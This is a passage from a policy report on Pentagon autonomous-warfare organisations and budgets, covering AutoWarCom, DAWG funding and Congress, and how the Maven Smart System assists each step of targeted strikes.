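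The DIU page also lists technologies the office wanted, including automatic target recognition, which is software that picks out likely targets in images from cameras and other sensors. This is close to the part of warfare that worries Klippenstein, but software can recognize a missile launcher without being able to identify a person. DIU did not connect its list with SOCOM or the Center.

### AutoWarCom and Project Agincourt

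On September 30 Hegseth announced that AutoWarCom would be a four-star combatant command, equal in rank to SOCOM and considerably larger than a sub-unified command. He was speaking to more than 500 junior officers and enlisted troops at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that he presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. Hegseth argued that Ukraine had shown that no single type of drone wins a war and that a military needs a system built to adapt. Vincent's account does not mention the sub-unified command that he had promised five months earlier.

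AutoWarCom would have its own manpower, budget and acquisition powers, most of which normally belong to the services. Hegseth called these "service-like authorities." He also ordered the services to phase in new job specialties so that a soldier could spend a career working with autonomous systems instead of returning to the infantry after one assignment.

SOCOM is the obvious model for AutoWarCom, but SOCOM buys specialized equipment for its own forces, while units across the military use drones. The Army has normally bought small quadcopters for its platoons, and since June the portfolio manager has been able to direct those purchases. AutoWarCom could become a third organization involved in buying the same aircraft. The published plans do not explain how the portfolio manager and the new command would divide that work.

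Hegseth set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the command over the following year. The name refers to the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army, and Hegseth likened their longbows to cheap drones that can destroy expensive weapons. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, who took leave from his post as director of DIU. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a SEAL senior chief petty officer. He is helping build a four-star headquarters and reports directly to the defense secretary, which is unusual for an enlisted man.

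Strasiser previously led drone development at SEAL Team 6, officially called Naval Special Warfare Development Group, which is one of JSOC's best-known manhunting units. His appointment to lead AutoWarCom suggests that Hegseth wanted someone with a commando's experience of buying and adapting equipment quickly to shape the new command. It doesn't show that AutoWarCom will take over any of SEAL Team 6's missions.

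In an open letter on October 21, West and Strasiser promised to move buying decisions and money to frontline units, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They would measure success by how fast a battlefield problem got a working solution that the military could produce in quantity. Under such a system, a unit whose drones kept losing radio links to jamming might pay an engineer to change the radios within days, without waiting for a program office in Washington.

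This plan is in tension with the June memo, in which Hegseth centralized decisions about drones in one office. The two could be compatible if the center sets technical standards and each unit buys what it needs within them. West and Strasiser also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." But they chose to measure speed, and a fast solution may still be unreliable or dangerous to bystanders.

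The services also began to reorganize. At an Army convention on October 14, Hegseth said that each service would establish a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A component command is one service's contribution to a combatant command, and SOCOM gets most of its people from its component commands. AutoWarCom could do the same and keep its own headquarters relatively small.

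Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle had already ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command the day after the Quantico speech, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The command's name resembles those of other autonomous warfare organizations. Telle also wanted a single office to buy the Army's priority autonomous systems. His order did not name a leader for the new command, which may become the Army's component of AutoWarCom.

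Former defense officials and contracting experts told The Intercept that the plans invited waste, fraud and abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Intercept also said the command's buying powers were designed in a way that thwarts effective oversight. Those powers did not yet exist, so these criticisms were predictions. GAO's findings of weak civilian oversight of SOCOM give them some support, since AutoWarCom could end up handling far more equipment.

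The critics had a similar concern about Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril. Anduril could profit if the study recommends buying more autonomous weapons. Project Meridian is separate from Project Agincourt, and Hegseth did not put Meridian's leaders in charge of AutoWarCom.

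### The November 30 memo

West and Strasiser turned the plan into a timetable in a one-page memo on November 30. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, it set four dates:

- By December 4, 2026, Project Agincourt was to send instructions to the joint force and direct the services to create career fields for robotics.
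- By December 31, it is to confer with Congress about the powers the command would need.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice for the first permanent commander.
- By October 1, 2027, AutoWarCom is to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin some of its work.

West and Strasiser also reported that the Pentagon had approved the command's mission. AutoWarCom is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the military and industry together to build and sustain affordable drones in large numbers. It is also meant to "deliver persistent combat power" while "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on each encounter than the United States does.

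Most of that mission concerns production and supply. The phrase about combat power could include commanding drones in battle, or it could mean supplying them to regional commanders, as SOCOM usually does with its forces. The mission as Vincent quotes it does not mention targeted killing, human approval of strikes or special operations, and it does not specify whether AutoWarCom will choose targets or only provide the drones.

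Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorization in law. Section 161 of title 10 appears more permissive, and Trump cited it in December 2018 when he ordered the creation of Space Command. A combatant command called AutoWarCom might therefore be possible without a new statute.

The "service-like authorities" are a stronger reason to go to Congress. SOCOM's commander has his own purchasing authority because Congress put it in section 167 of the same title, and AutoWarCom's commander would need a similar provision to hold such authority permanently. The command also needs money, and Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill that might not pass. The Senate would also have to confirm the commander. In October, Mark Cancian, a defense analyst at the Center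 for Strategic and International Studies, judged in *Reshaping Defense* (2026) that all of Hegseth's autumn initiatives faced a long process. The deadline for consulting Congress falls three days before newly elected members take office, which leaves the outgoing Congress little time to act on any proposal.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," though Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has.

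His June memo let the portfolio manager approve programs, direct contracting offices and shape budget requests without a new law. But the order had to stay within existing law and the rules for moving money between accounts, and statutes required him to keep certain decisions. He might give AutoWarCom's commander some of the same powers and assign staff from elsewhere, but the command would then depend on borrowed staff and on powers that a later secretary could withdraw. It could start work by October 2027, but it would be weaker than the command Hegseth described at Quantico.

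### What became of DAWG and the Center

Vincent does not mention DAWG in either account of AutoWarCom. It would make sense for the new command to absorb DAWG, because Project Agincourt is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and DAWG is among the largest. Hegseth could probably move the group by order, since the Pentagon created it without a statute, but the money Congress provides for it would be harder to redirect. No published order had moved DAWG by early December, so the last documented arrangement was the one from June, in which its staff were in SOCOM and the portfolio manager directed it.

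There is even less information about the Center. Hegseth did not name it in the June memo, and it does not appear in Vincent's accounts of the September speech or the November memo. The omission from the June memo would make sense if the Center were an operational unit, because Hegseth was reorganizing how drones were developed and bought. It would also make sense if the Center were a minor office or did not yet exist.

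If the Center is the proving ground in Mississippi, it could have remained under SOCOM while the larger plans changed. Companies' proposals were due two weeks after Hegseth announced AutoWarCom, and no cancellation is known. The portfolio manager would have a say in the testing there, but SOCOM could still run the site and train its own crews. AutoWarCom might later want the ranges for the whole military.

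SOCOM could also have quietly dropped or renamed the Center once Hegseth decided on a bigger command. Without a published order to move or close it, the most cautious assumption is that it remained a SOCOM project, at whatever stage it had reached in April.

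## The money requested and what Congress did

Klippenstein found no Pentagon request for initial money for the Center. The Pentagon requested more than $74 billion overall for drones and defenses against drones, most of it for DAWG. By late November 2026, almost two months into the fiscal year, Congress had passed neither of the bills meant to provide that money.

### What the $74 billion is for

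The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides on the request, divides the $74.2 billion requested for drones into $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The $20.6 billion covers one-way attack drones, defenses against small drones, and large programs such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft in flight.

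The slides do not name DAWG, but most of its money appears to fall under "drone dominance." SOFX's *Pentagon Requests $75 Billion for Drones, but $53.6 Billion Hinges on Reconciliation* (2026), an article on a special operations news site, divides DAWG's $54.6 billion into $1 billion of discretionary money and $53.6 billion of mandatory money, which exactly matches the "drone dominance" figure. The other $1 billion may explain why defense officials spoke of $75 billion for drones in April, since adding it to the two amounts on the slides gives $75.2 billion. Trimble's *Debrief*, an Aviation Week report, also gives DAWG's total as $54.6 billion.

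So about 98 percent of DAWG's request depended on a reconciliation bill. The slides list five areas for the $53.6 billion but give no amount for any of them:

- Contested logistics, which means supplying troops while an enemy is attacking the supply lines.
- Collaborative autonomy, in which machines coordinate with one another.
- Force generation, the military's term for organizing, training and equipping units.
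- Counter autonomous systems, or stopping the other side's drones.
- Asset purchases and an "industrial demand signal", which means buying enough drones that companies have a reason to expand their factories.

Collaborative autonomy is the area that bears most directly on who picks the target. Drones that divide up a search need a rule for what to do when one finds something, which could be to report it to an operator or to attack it. The slides don't describe this rule. Todd Harrison, a defense expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said in April that he would look first for a better description of what DAWG would spend the money on.

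According to SOFX, DAWG took over several systems from Replicator, including the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition for use against armored vehicles, and the Ghost-X, a drone for reconnaissance and attack. Some of DAWG's money would presumably buy weapons like these, which are for ordinary battlefields and have no particular connection with hunting individuals.

DAWG's funding would rise from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much. Pentagon officials called this the largest year-over-year increase for any program or office in the request. The comparison is a little misleading because the 2026 figure covers one year, while the slides describe the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment". If DAWG spread that money evenly over five years, it would have about $10.7 billion a year on top of its regular budget. That is still nearly 50 times its 2026 funding, and about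 as much as SOCOM spends each year on all its operations and maintenance.

### SOCOM's own request

DAWG's staff belonged to SOCOM, but the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG was not a raise for special operations. SOCOM requested $13.7 billion for operation, maintenance and procurement, about a quarter of DAWG's request, so DAWG's money cannot be inside those accounts. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) places it among the defense-wide accounts, next to funds for expanding the arms industry.

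SOAA, which lobbies for special operations forces, puts SOCOM's increase at about $1.5 billion and its whole budget at just over 1 percent of defense spending. Counting the reconciliation money SOCOM already had in 2026 makes the increase smaller. Christopher Miller, a former acting defense secretary who chairs SOAA's board, argues that the command is badly short of money. He says its budget has been flat since 2019 while demand for its forces has risen by 300 percent. He also says Adm. Bradley told the House Armed Services Committee in March that SOCOM had turned down 70 requests for its forces. Miller wants SOCOM to get at least $24 billion a year by 2031, which is less than half of what DAWG asked for in a single request.

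SOCOM was also shifting its own purchases toward drones, on a much smaller scale. It bought 12 crewed OA-1K Skyraider II light attack planes in 2025 and six in 2026, but planned to buy only two in 2027, while it nearly tripled its spending on the Reaper drone. Jack Barry, SOAA's deputy chief of staff, says the larger budget pays for a whole cycle from prototype through testing to doctrine, and for teaching small units to work with unmanned machines. The Center could fit anywhere in that cycle. If it was a training or testing office, it would have competed for a share of SOCOM's $13.7 billion and had no obvious claim on the far larger sum the Pentagon wanted for DAWG.

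### How reconciliation works

Congress created reconciliation in 1974 to bring taxes and spending into line with its own budget plan. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, which the President does not sign. In it they instruct particular committees to change spending or revenue by given amounts. For defense, the armed services committees write the text, although they normally cannot provide money. The Senate limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it, and it can pass with 51 votes, or 50 plus the Vice President's. Once the President signs the bill, the money is available without further appropriation.

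Republicans used this procedure in 2025 to give the Pentagon about $150 billion. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon asked for $350 billion more this way, including DAWG's $53.6 billion.

Money from a reconciliation law usually comes with fewer instructions than a yearly appropriation. The appropriations committees publish tables that divide each account into hundreds of programs, and the Pentagon normally needs their consent to move more than a small amount between programs. The committees can also forbid particular uses, and they review each program again the following year. The 2025 reconciliation law set separate sums for many purposes, but it often described each one in a single phrase, and the money stayed available for several years.

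The Senate's Byrd rule makes it harder to attach conditions to money in a reconciliation bill. Any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A ban on DAWG spending its money on drones that attack people without an operator's approval might not survive, because its purpose is to set weapons policy. In a yearly spending bill, a limit of this form would be routine. The minority party would also have more power to insist on it there, because a spending bill in practice needs 60 votes to pass the Senate.

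There is a reasonable case for giving DAWG flexibility in choosing equipment. In Ukraine, a drone that works in spring may be useless by autumn because the other side has learned to jam it. The Pentagon draws up its budget more than a year before it spends the money, so if Congress fixed the amounts for particular models, DAWG might have to buy obsolete ones. But this doesn't explain why the request needed to be so vague about how DAWG would divide $53.6 billion among five purposes.

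The Senate Appropriations Committee, led by the President's fellow Republicans, objected to the procedure on other grounds. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, and that one-time funding does not create that expectation. It also disputes that reconciliation is fast. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half the money to contracts or other obligations. At that rate, DAWG would have needed years to spend its share even if Congress had provided all of it.

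### What the spending bills give DAWG

In June, Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defense. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that by November 23 Sen. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, considered Congress "out of time" to pass one and expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion than to $1.5 trillion. Any unfinished bill dies when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and supporters would have to begin again.

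Lawmakers wrote the yearly spending bills without assuming that the reconciliation money would arrive. Washington Technology put DAWG first in its list of the biggest losses the defense-wide accounts would take without that money.

| Measure | Money for DAWG | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation request | $53.6 billion | Congress had not passed a bill |
| Discretionary request | $1 billion | Depends on the yearly spending bill |
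| House appropriations bill | $1 billion | Committee approved it on June 24 |
| Senate appropriations bill | "Additional" $3 billion | Committee draft of November |
| Stopgap funding | Normally the 2026 rate, $225.9 million a year | In force in mid-November |

The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill by 34 votes to 27, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). A committee summary lists $1 billion for DAWG, exactly the discretionary request, and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the drone-defense organization. The committee thus gave more to stopping drones than to DAWG, while the Pentagon had prioritized DAWG.

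The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed more. *Defense, 2027*, its summary of the November draft, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for the task force. The summary doesn't specify whether the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the request, so DAWG's total would be either $3 billion or $4 billion. The higher figure is about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted and nearly 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget. The committee spread the drone money across the military services.

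The committee funded other programs more fully. It moved almost $69 billion from the reconciliation request into its regular bill. It provided $40.6 billion of the $43.4 billion that the administration had wanted for long-term munitions contracts, and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system, whose budget is about $18 billion on the Pentagon's slides. DAWG accounted for 15 percent of the $350 billion reconciliation request but, if its $3 billion belongs to the $69 billion, for only about 4 percent of what the committee moved. The committee's bill totaled $25 million less than the request, so to add money for munitions, drones and missile defense, it had to find nearly the same amount elsewhere.

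DAWG lost most of its money because the administration had put that money in a bill that Congress did not pass. Neither committee's summary suggests that members held back money out of concern about autonomous weapons. The Senate summary calls DAWG's work "necessary" and explains the extra $3 billion as a way to put more of it in the regular budget.

While the bills waited, the Pentagon ran on a stopgap law. At the 2026 rate, DAWG would get about $19 million a month, while its request averaged $4.5 billion a month. A program could keep going if it had money left from the 2025 reconciliation law. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes an official of the missile defense program who gave that explanation in November. A stopgap law extends yearly appropriations but does not renew reconciliation funds, so the leftover money helps only until it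 is spent. The amount DAWG had left is not public.

The Pentagon could not easily make up the difference from other accounts. Congress caps the amount the Pentagon may transfer each year, usually at several billion dollars, and each transfer takes money from something else. If the reconciliation bill fails, DAWG will most likely have a few billion dollars, a large budget by 2025 standards but far too small to pay for the drone force in the April request. AutoWarCom would also lose its planned start-up money.

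If SOCOM meant to open the Center in October 2026 with new money, the stopgap's usual ban on new programs would have delayed it. SOCOM could still have assigned existing staff to the Center and paid its costs from an account that continued at the old rate.

### The authorization bills

Neither chamber had an easy time with the defense authorization act. Members fought mainly about the war with Iran.

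The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version, S. 4784, by a vote of 18 to 9 on June 10. The bill authorizes $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon, only $239 million more than the discretionary request, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). On July 14, Democrats stopped the bill from reaching the Senate floor because President Trump had gone to war without consulting Congress. The vote was 50 to 46 in favor, short of the 60 needed, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*.

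In the House, a first attempt to bring up the companion bill, H.R. 8800, failed. The bill passed on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The terms of the debate called for the House to join it to the SAVE America Act, a bill for stricter voter identification that had stalled in the Senate. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until he received that act. On September 3, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that Congress had still not passed a defense authorization act. A later, undated analysis by the watchdog group POGO describes the defense authorization act as "almost done", but no final version is known from before December 5.

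The House bill has several sections on autonomy. The table of contents in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists these:

- Section 111 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that physically destroy small drones.
- Section 221 would require test and training corridors for small unmanned aircraft.
- Section 222 concerns how autonomously unmanned surface vessels must be able to operate.
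- Section 231 would start a pilot program on technology to authenticate "human authorization for consequential actions" and attribute it to a person.
- Section 253 calls for a plan for experimental reconnaissance and security units built around drones.

Section 231 comes closest to addressing the worry about automated killing. If the military applied the section's program for verifying approvals to strikes, it could produce a reliable record of which officer approved an attack and when, which would help investigators after a mistake. But the program would not itself require anyone to approve an attack, and an officer may still give a verified approval too hastily.

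Section 221 addresses a shortage of test sites, and a similar shortage is behind SOCOM's plans for Stennis, but the section's title doesn't mention Stennis or SOCOM. The bill's first five parts cover buying, research, operations, troop numbers and personnel policy, and none of their section titles mentions the Center or DAWG. That is weak evidence of indifference, because an instruction about a small office would more likely appear in the committee's report, and any money for it would more likely appear in the funding tables at the back of the bill.

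### The proposed robotics command

The Senate bill would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service. The House committee's bill had no such language, so negotiators merging the two bills would have to decide whether to keep the provision. DefenseScoop reports that the command would have special authority over testing and evaluation, and limited authority to buy equipment so that it could get new systems to troops sooner.

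The case for such a command resembles the one for SOCOM in 1986, when Congress, over the Pentagon's objections, gave special operations forces that the services had neglected a four-star advocate. Drones could be in a similar position. An Air Force general choosing between a crewed fighter and thousands of cheap drones has spent a career among fighter pilots, and drones have no comparable group of supporters. Authority over testing would also address delays, since a program that waits months for a range, a radio frequency or a safety review will fall behind an enemy that changes its drones every few weeks.

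However, an infantry platoon needs quadcopters that suit its tactics, and its officers may judge them better than a distant headquarters can. The doubts that AutoWarCom could duplicate the portfolio manager's work and escape civilian oversight also apply here. The word "limited" in the Senate's proposal may reflect some caution about oversight.

If the Senate provision became law, it could give AutoWarCom the statutory basis Vincent says it needs, but probably not all the buying power Hegseth described.

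Whether the command would direct operations matters more for targeted killing. Its testing and buying powers would let it influence how much autonomy a drone has, but a regional commander would normally decide where to use the drone and against whom.

### Whether anyone in Congress asked about the Center

In early December, it was still unclear whether the Center would pass through Congress without a hearing, as Klippenstein had predicted, because Congress had not finished the bills that would fund and authorize SOCOM's work for the year. Congress had taken up military autonomy before the spring hearings on SOCOM. Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote on April 21, the day before Klippenstein's article, that the committee had already held three briefings or hearings with officials from DAWG, the drone-defense task force and the "Drone Dominance" team.

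The tone of that message supports Klippenstein's view that Congress oversees these programs weakly. The committee's Republicans called the department's approach "fantastic". Defending SOCOM's budget before the Senate at the end of April, Bradley asked for more aerial and waterborne drones and "more exquisite ranges" for training. Sen. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, opened by saying that SOCOM's funding had not kept up with demand. Three weeks later, SOCOM advertised its Mississippi proving ground. Wicker represents that state, but no known document connects him with the choice of site.

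No known committee report mentions the Center, but it is hard to be sure that nobody asked about it. Senators often send written questions after a hearing, and the answers may appear in print months later. A senator could also have raised the Center in a closed session. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the full Senate Armed Services Committee and six of its seven subcommittees closed their drafting sessions on the bill.

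### What Congress can see of secret special operations spending

The public budget may show only a total for a classified program, but the Pentagon also sends classified justification books to the armed services and appropriations committees. The committees respond in classified annexes to their reports, where they can set amounts and give instructions. Other members can generally arrange to read an annex in a secure room, but few do because they cannot take notes away with them and often have no cleared aide to help them interpret it.

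The Pentagon further restricts its most sensitive work by putting it in special access programs, which only people on an approved list may know about. Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary must report on these programs to the defense committees every year, including the money requested for each, and must normally give 30 days' notice before starting a new one. The secretary can waive the full report if it would harm national security. In that case, only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive the information, and they cannot discuss it with colleagues who vote on the program's budget.

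A separate rule, section 130f of the same title, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that includes lethal and capture missions outside declared theaters of active armed conflict. Many of JSOC's manhunts would qualify, so the committees would learn of a targeted killing in Somalia, for example, soon after it happened. But the notice need not describe the software that helped find the target or include how long an officer spent reviewing its output, so members would have to ask for those details.

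The Center may not fall under any of these special rules. The Pentagon named it in an unclassified budget document, although some of its work might be secret. Any member of the four committees could request its charter and budget and ask where it sits in the chain of command, in a closed session if necessary.

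## How AI enters a targeted strike

At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. Commanders rerouted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target, according to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017). The bombs killed civilians but not Saddam, whom American soldiers captured eight months later. The crew hit the assigned location, but the belief that Saddam was there was mistaken, and a faster bomber would not have corrected it.

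The American military divides such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech in which Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's top officer, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Others later added "engage" and "assess". *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. Department of Defense's targeting manual, places the steps under dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the normal planning cycle. A manhunt often involves months of searching and a few minutes in which the man is visible and commanders have to decide.

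The military can use AI at any of the six steps, so readers learn little from a statement that it used AI in a strike unless they also know which step involved AI.

### The Maven Smart System

American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so in April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to train software to watch some of it. Google worked on the early software but pulled out in 2018 after protests. Palantir, a data analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and text in a single display (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Other contractors helped train Maven's computer vision, the software that recognizes objects in images.

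Early versions of Maven worked poorly. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, describes a trial in Somalia where analysts soon stopped using the software. It examined each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered as the software found it in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked everything in view. Maven's managers sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Opinions of the software began to improve when it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

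In 2024 a new contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

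Manson says that every combatant command, including SOCOM, now uses Maven. Special operations forces therefore have AI for finding targets whether or not the Center opens. This fits Klippenstein's argument that the Center would not need a large budget, but it also means that the Center isn't needed to bring AI into manhunts.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Suppose an enemy crew has parked a missile launcher among farm buildings. To find it, the military collects drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. Computer vision marks objects that look like launchers, and Maven puts them on a shared map. An analyst who once watched hours of video can now spend more of that time checking the software's marks, while other people decide where the drones fly. With full automation, software would make that decision too. It might keep sending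 drones to places that resembled earlier finds, and nobody would know what it had missed elsewhere.

Fixing the launcher means establishing exactly where it is and identifying it well enough to act. Software can match a radar return with a drone picture and calculate coordinates. A person checks that the object is a launcher and not a grain truck or a decoy. The coordinates can be wrong even when the identification is right. Manson describes a strike in Afghanistan in 2001 in which the battery of a targeting device ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile struck the Americans who had called for it. A fully automated system would treat any match above a chosen score as confirmed. A commander would have set that score beforehand, perhaps weeks earlier, and nobody would check this particular object.

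If the launcher then drives off, someone has to track it. Software links the marks from one video frame to the next and estimates where a vehicle will reappear after it passes behind a building. The drone's crew watches for changes that matter to the decision, such as a bus pulling alongside. If drones handed off the tracking to one another without a crew, they could lose the launcher in traffic and follow a similar truck instead, and the map would still show one unbroken track.

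In the targeting step, people decide whether to attack and with which weapon. They need the launcher's position, a list of available weapons, an estimate of the blast, the locations of protected sites such as hospitals, and the rules for the operation. Maven can already pair a target with a weapon. During the war with Iran, it also used large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to Manson. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, judges whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. To automate this step fully, the military would have to express that judgment as numbers in advance, such as how many civilian deaths it would accept in a strike on one launcher.

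At the engage step, the weapon needs coordinates, a laser spot or a picture from its own camera. Guidance software has steered missiles for decades. A person normally gives the order to fire and can sometimes divert the weapon in flight. With full automation, the weapon itself would search the farm and choose the launcher as its target.

Assessment begins with new video, satellite images and intercepted calls. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and mark a burned vehicle. People judge whether the launcher is out of action, whether to attack again and whether anyone else was hurt. One risk of full automation here is that the software could record its own mistakes as successes. If it mistook a grain truck for a launcher and then recorded "launcher destroyed", engineers might use that false record to train the next version.

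Manson counted six points in the decision cycle where people took part before Maven, though she did not match them to these six steps. With Maven, she says, software replaces people at three of those points, and a person only supervises at a fourth. People still make the final decision to strike. Her count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, before the war with Iran and Maven's largest expansion, so people may have a smaller role now.

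### Target recognition on drones, and the Reaper plan

Robert Work, who was deputy defense secretary when Maven began, described two kinds of autonomy to Manson. Autonomy "at rest" is software in a headquarters that finds targets and matches them with weapons, while autonomy "on the move" is in the drone or the weapon. Automatic target recognition can provide the second kind. For example, it can keep a loitering munition on course for a vehicle after jamming cuts its link to the operator.

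Under Replicator, the Pentagon tried to put Maven's recognition software on cheap attack drones so they could pick out Chinese warships. Its staff collected a large new set of ship images, and a demonstration video showed the software identifying Chinese destroyers. But getting the software onto commercial drones was difficult, and the manufacturers thought their own was good enough. On small boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose the ship it was following.

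A destroyer is close to the easiest target for such software because it is large, belongs to one of a few classes, and has mostly water around it. People in the program told Manson that a miss at sea is also less risky than one in a city, because it hits water rather than civilians.

Target recognition is harder on land. Maj. Raymond Anderson's 2026 thesis in Air University's *Ethical, Legal and Operational Challenges of AI-Driven Warfare and Autonomous Systems* is about the troops who direct air strikes from the ground. Anderson warns that target recognition produces false positives, works poorly in cities and can be deceived. He thinks it does not relieve these troops of mental work, because they have to check the machine's targets as well as estimate the damage around those targets.

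Image software also has trouble in unfamiliar surroundings. According to ARI, Maven's training images first came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and the software was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until engineers added satellite images of that country. An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In one well-known demonstration, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign led image software to read it as a speed limit sign. Special operations units, which might move from Somalia to Venezuela within a year, would face these problems more often than units that stay in one theater.

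SOCOM's plan for the MQ-9 Reaper combines software in a control center with software on the drones. According to SOFX's *SOCOM Triples MQ-9 Budget for Air-Launched Drone Swarms* (2026), the $48 million for the small-drone network would buy 93 drones of up to 55 pounds, 10 of up to 1,320 pounds, 16 pods to carry and release the drones, and five "human-machine teaming interfaces". The Air Force awarded Anduril a $50 million contract in November 2025 for one candidate drone, the ALTIUS-600.

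Budget documents describe the smaller drones as surveillance aircraft, so they would mainly help to find, fix and track targets. The larger ones are "signature managed", meaning they are harder to detect. SOFX infers from this that they might strike air defenses.

For a manhunt, the surveillance drones could matter more than the armed ones. A Reaper has a single vantage point at high altitude, while several small drones could watch every door of a house or fly low enough to photograph a face. They would also produce more video than a crew could follow. The order works out to about 20 drones per interface, although a crew would seldom fly that many at once. An interface could show only the software's alerts instead of every video feed, but the operator would then depend on the software to detect what matters.

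### Why a particular person is harder to identify

Launchers of one model come off the same production line and look nearly alike. Engineers can train software on thousands of pictures of them, and a new launcher will usually resemble those in the pictures. The software only has to establish that an object is a launcher of that model.

A targeted killing depends on identifying the figure on the screen as one particular man. Cameras on a high-flying drone usually show someone walking, but not a face clear enough to match to a photograph, and the military may have only a few old photographs of him. He may change his clothes, car and phone because he knows people are hunting him, and his brothers may live in the same house.

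Analysts rely on a chain of inferences to identify a target. One piece of intelligence connects the target's name with a phone, the phone's signal leads to a house, and an analyst concludes that the person leaving the house is the one who carries the phone. If each inference were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time. Software can make individual inferences more reliable by comparing voices, matching faces or learning a household's daily routine. But if the target has lent the phone to someone else, that can mislead the software as easily as an analyst.

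The consequences of a mistake also differ. An enemy launcher is a military object no matter who drives it. A man crossing a field is a lawful target only if his role or actions make him one, and his outline looks the same as a farmer's. Boats fall in between, since software can easily recognize a speedboat but cannot determine from its shape whether it carries drugs or fishermen.

During the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, Shabibi writes. A survivor said that he and two friends, who died, had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show who was inside or why they were there, so someone had to judge that during the raid.

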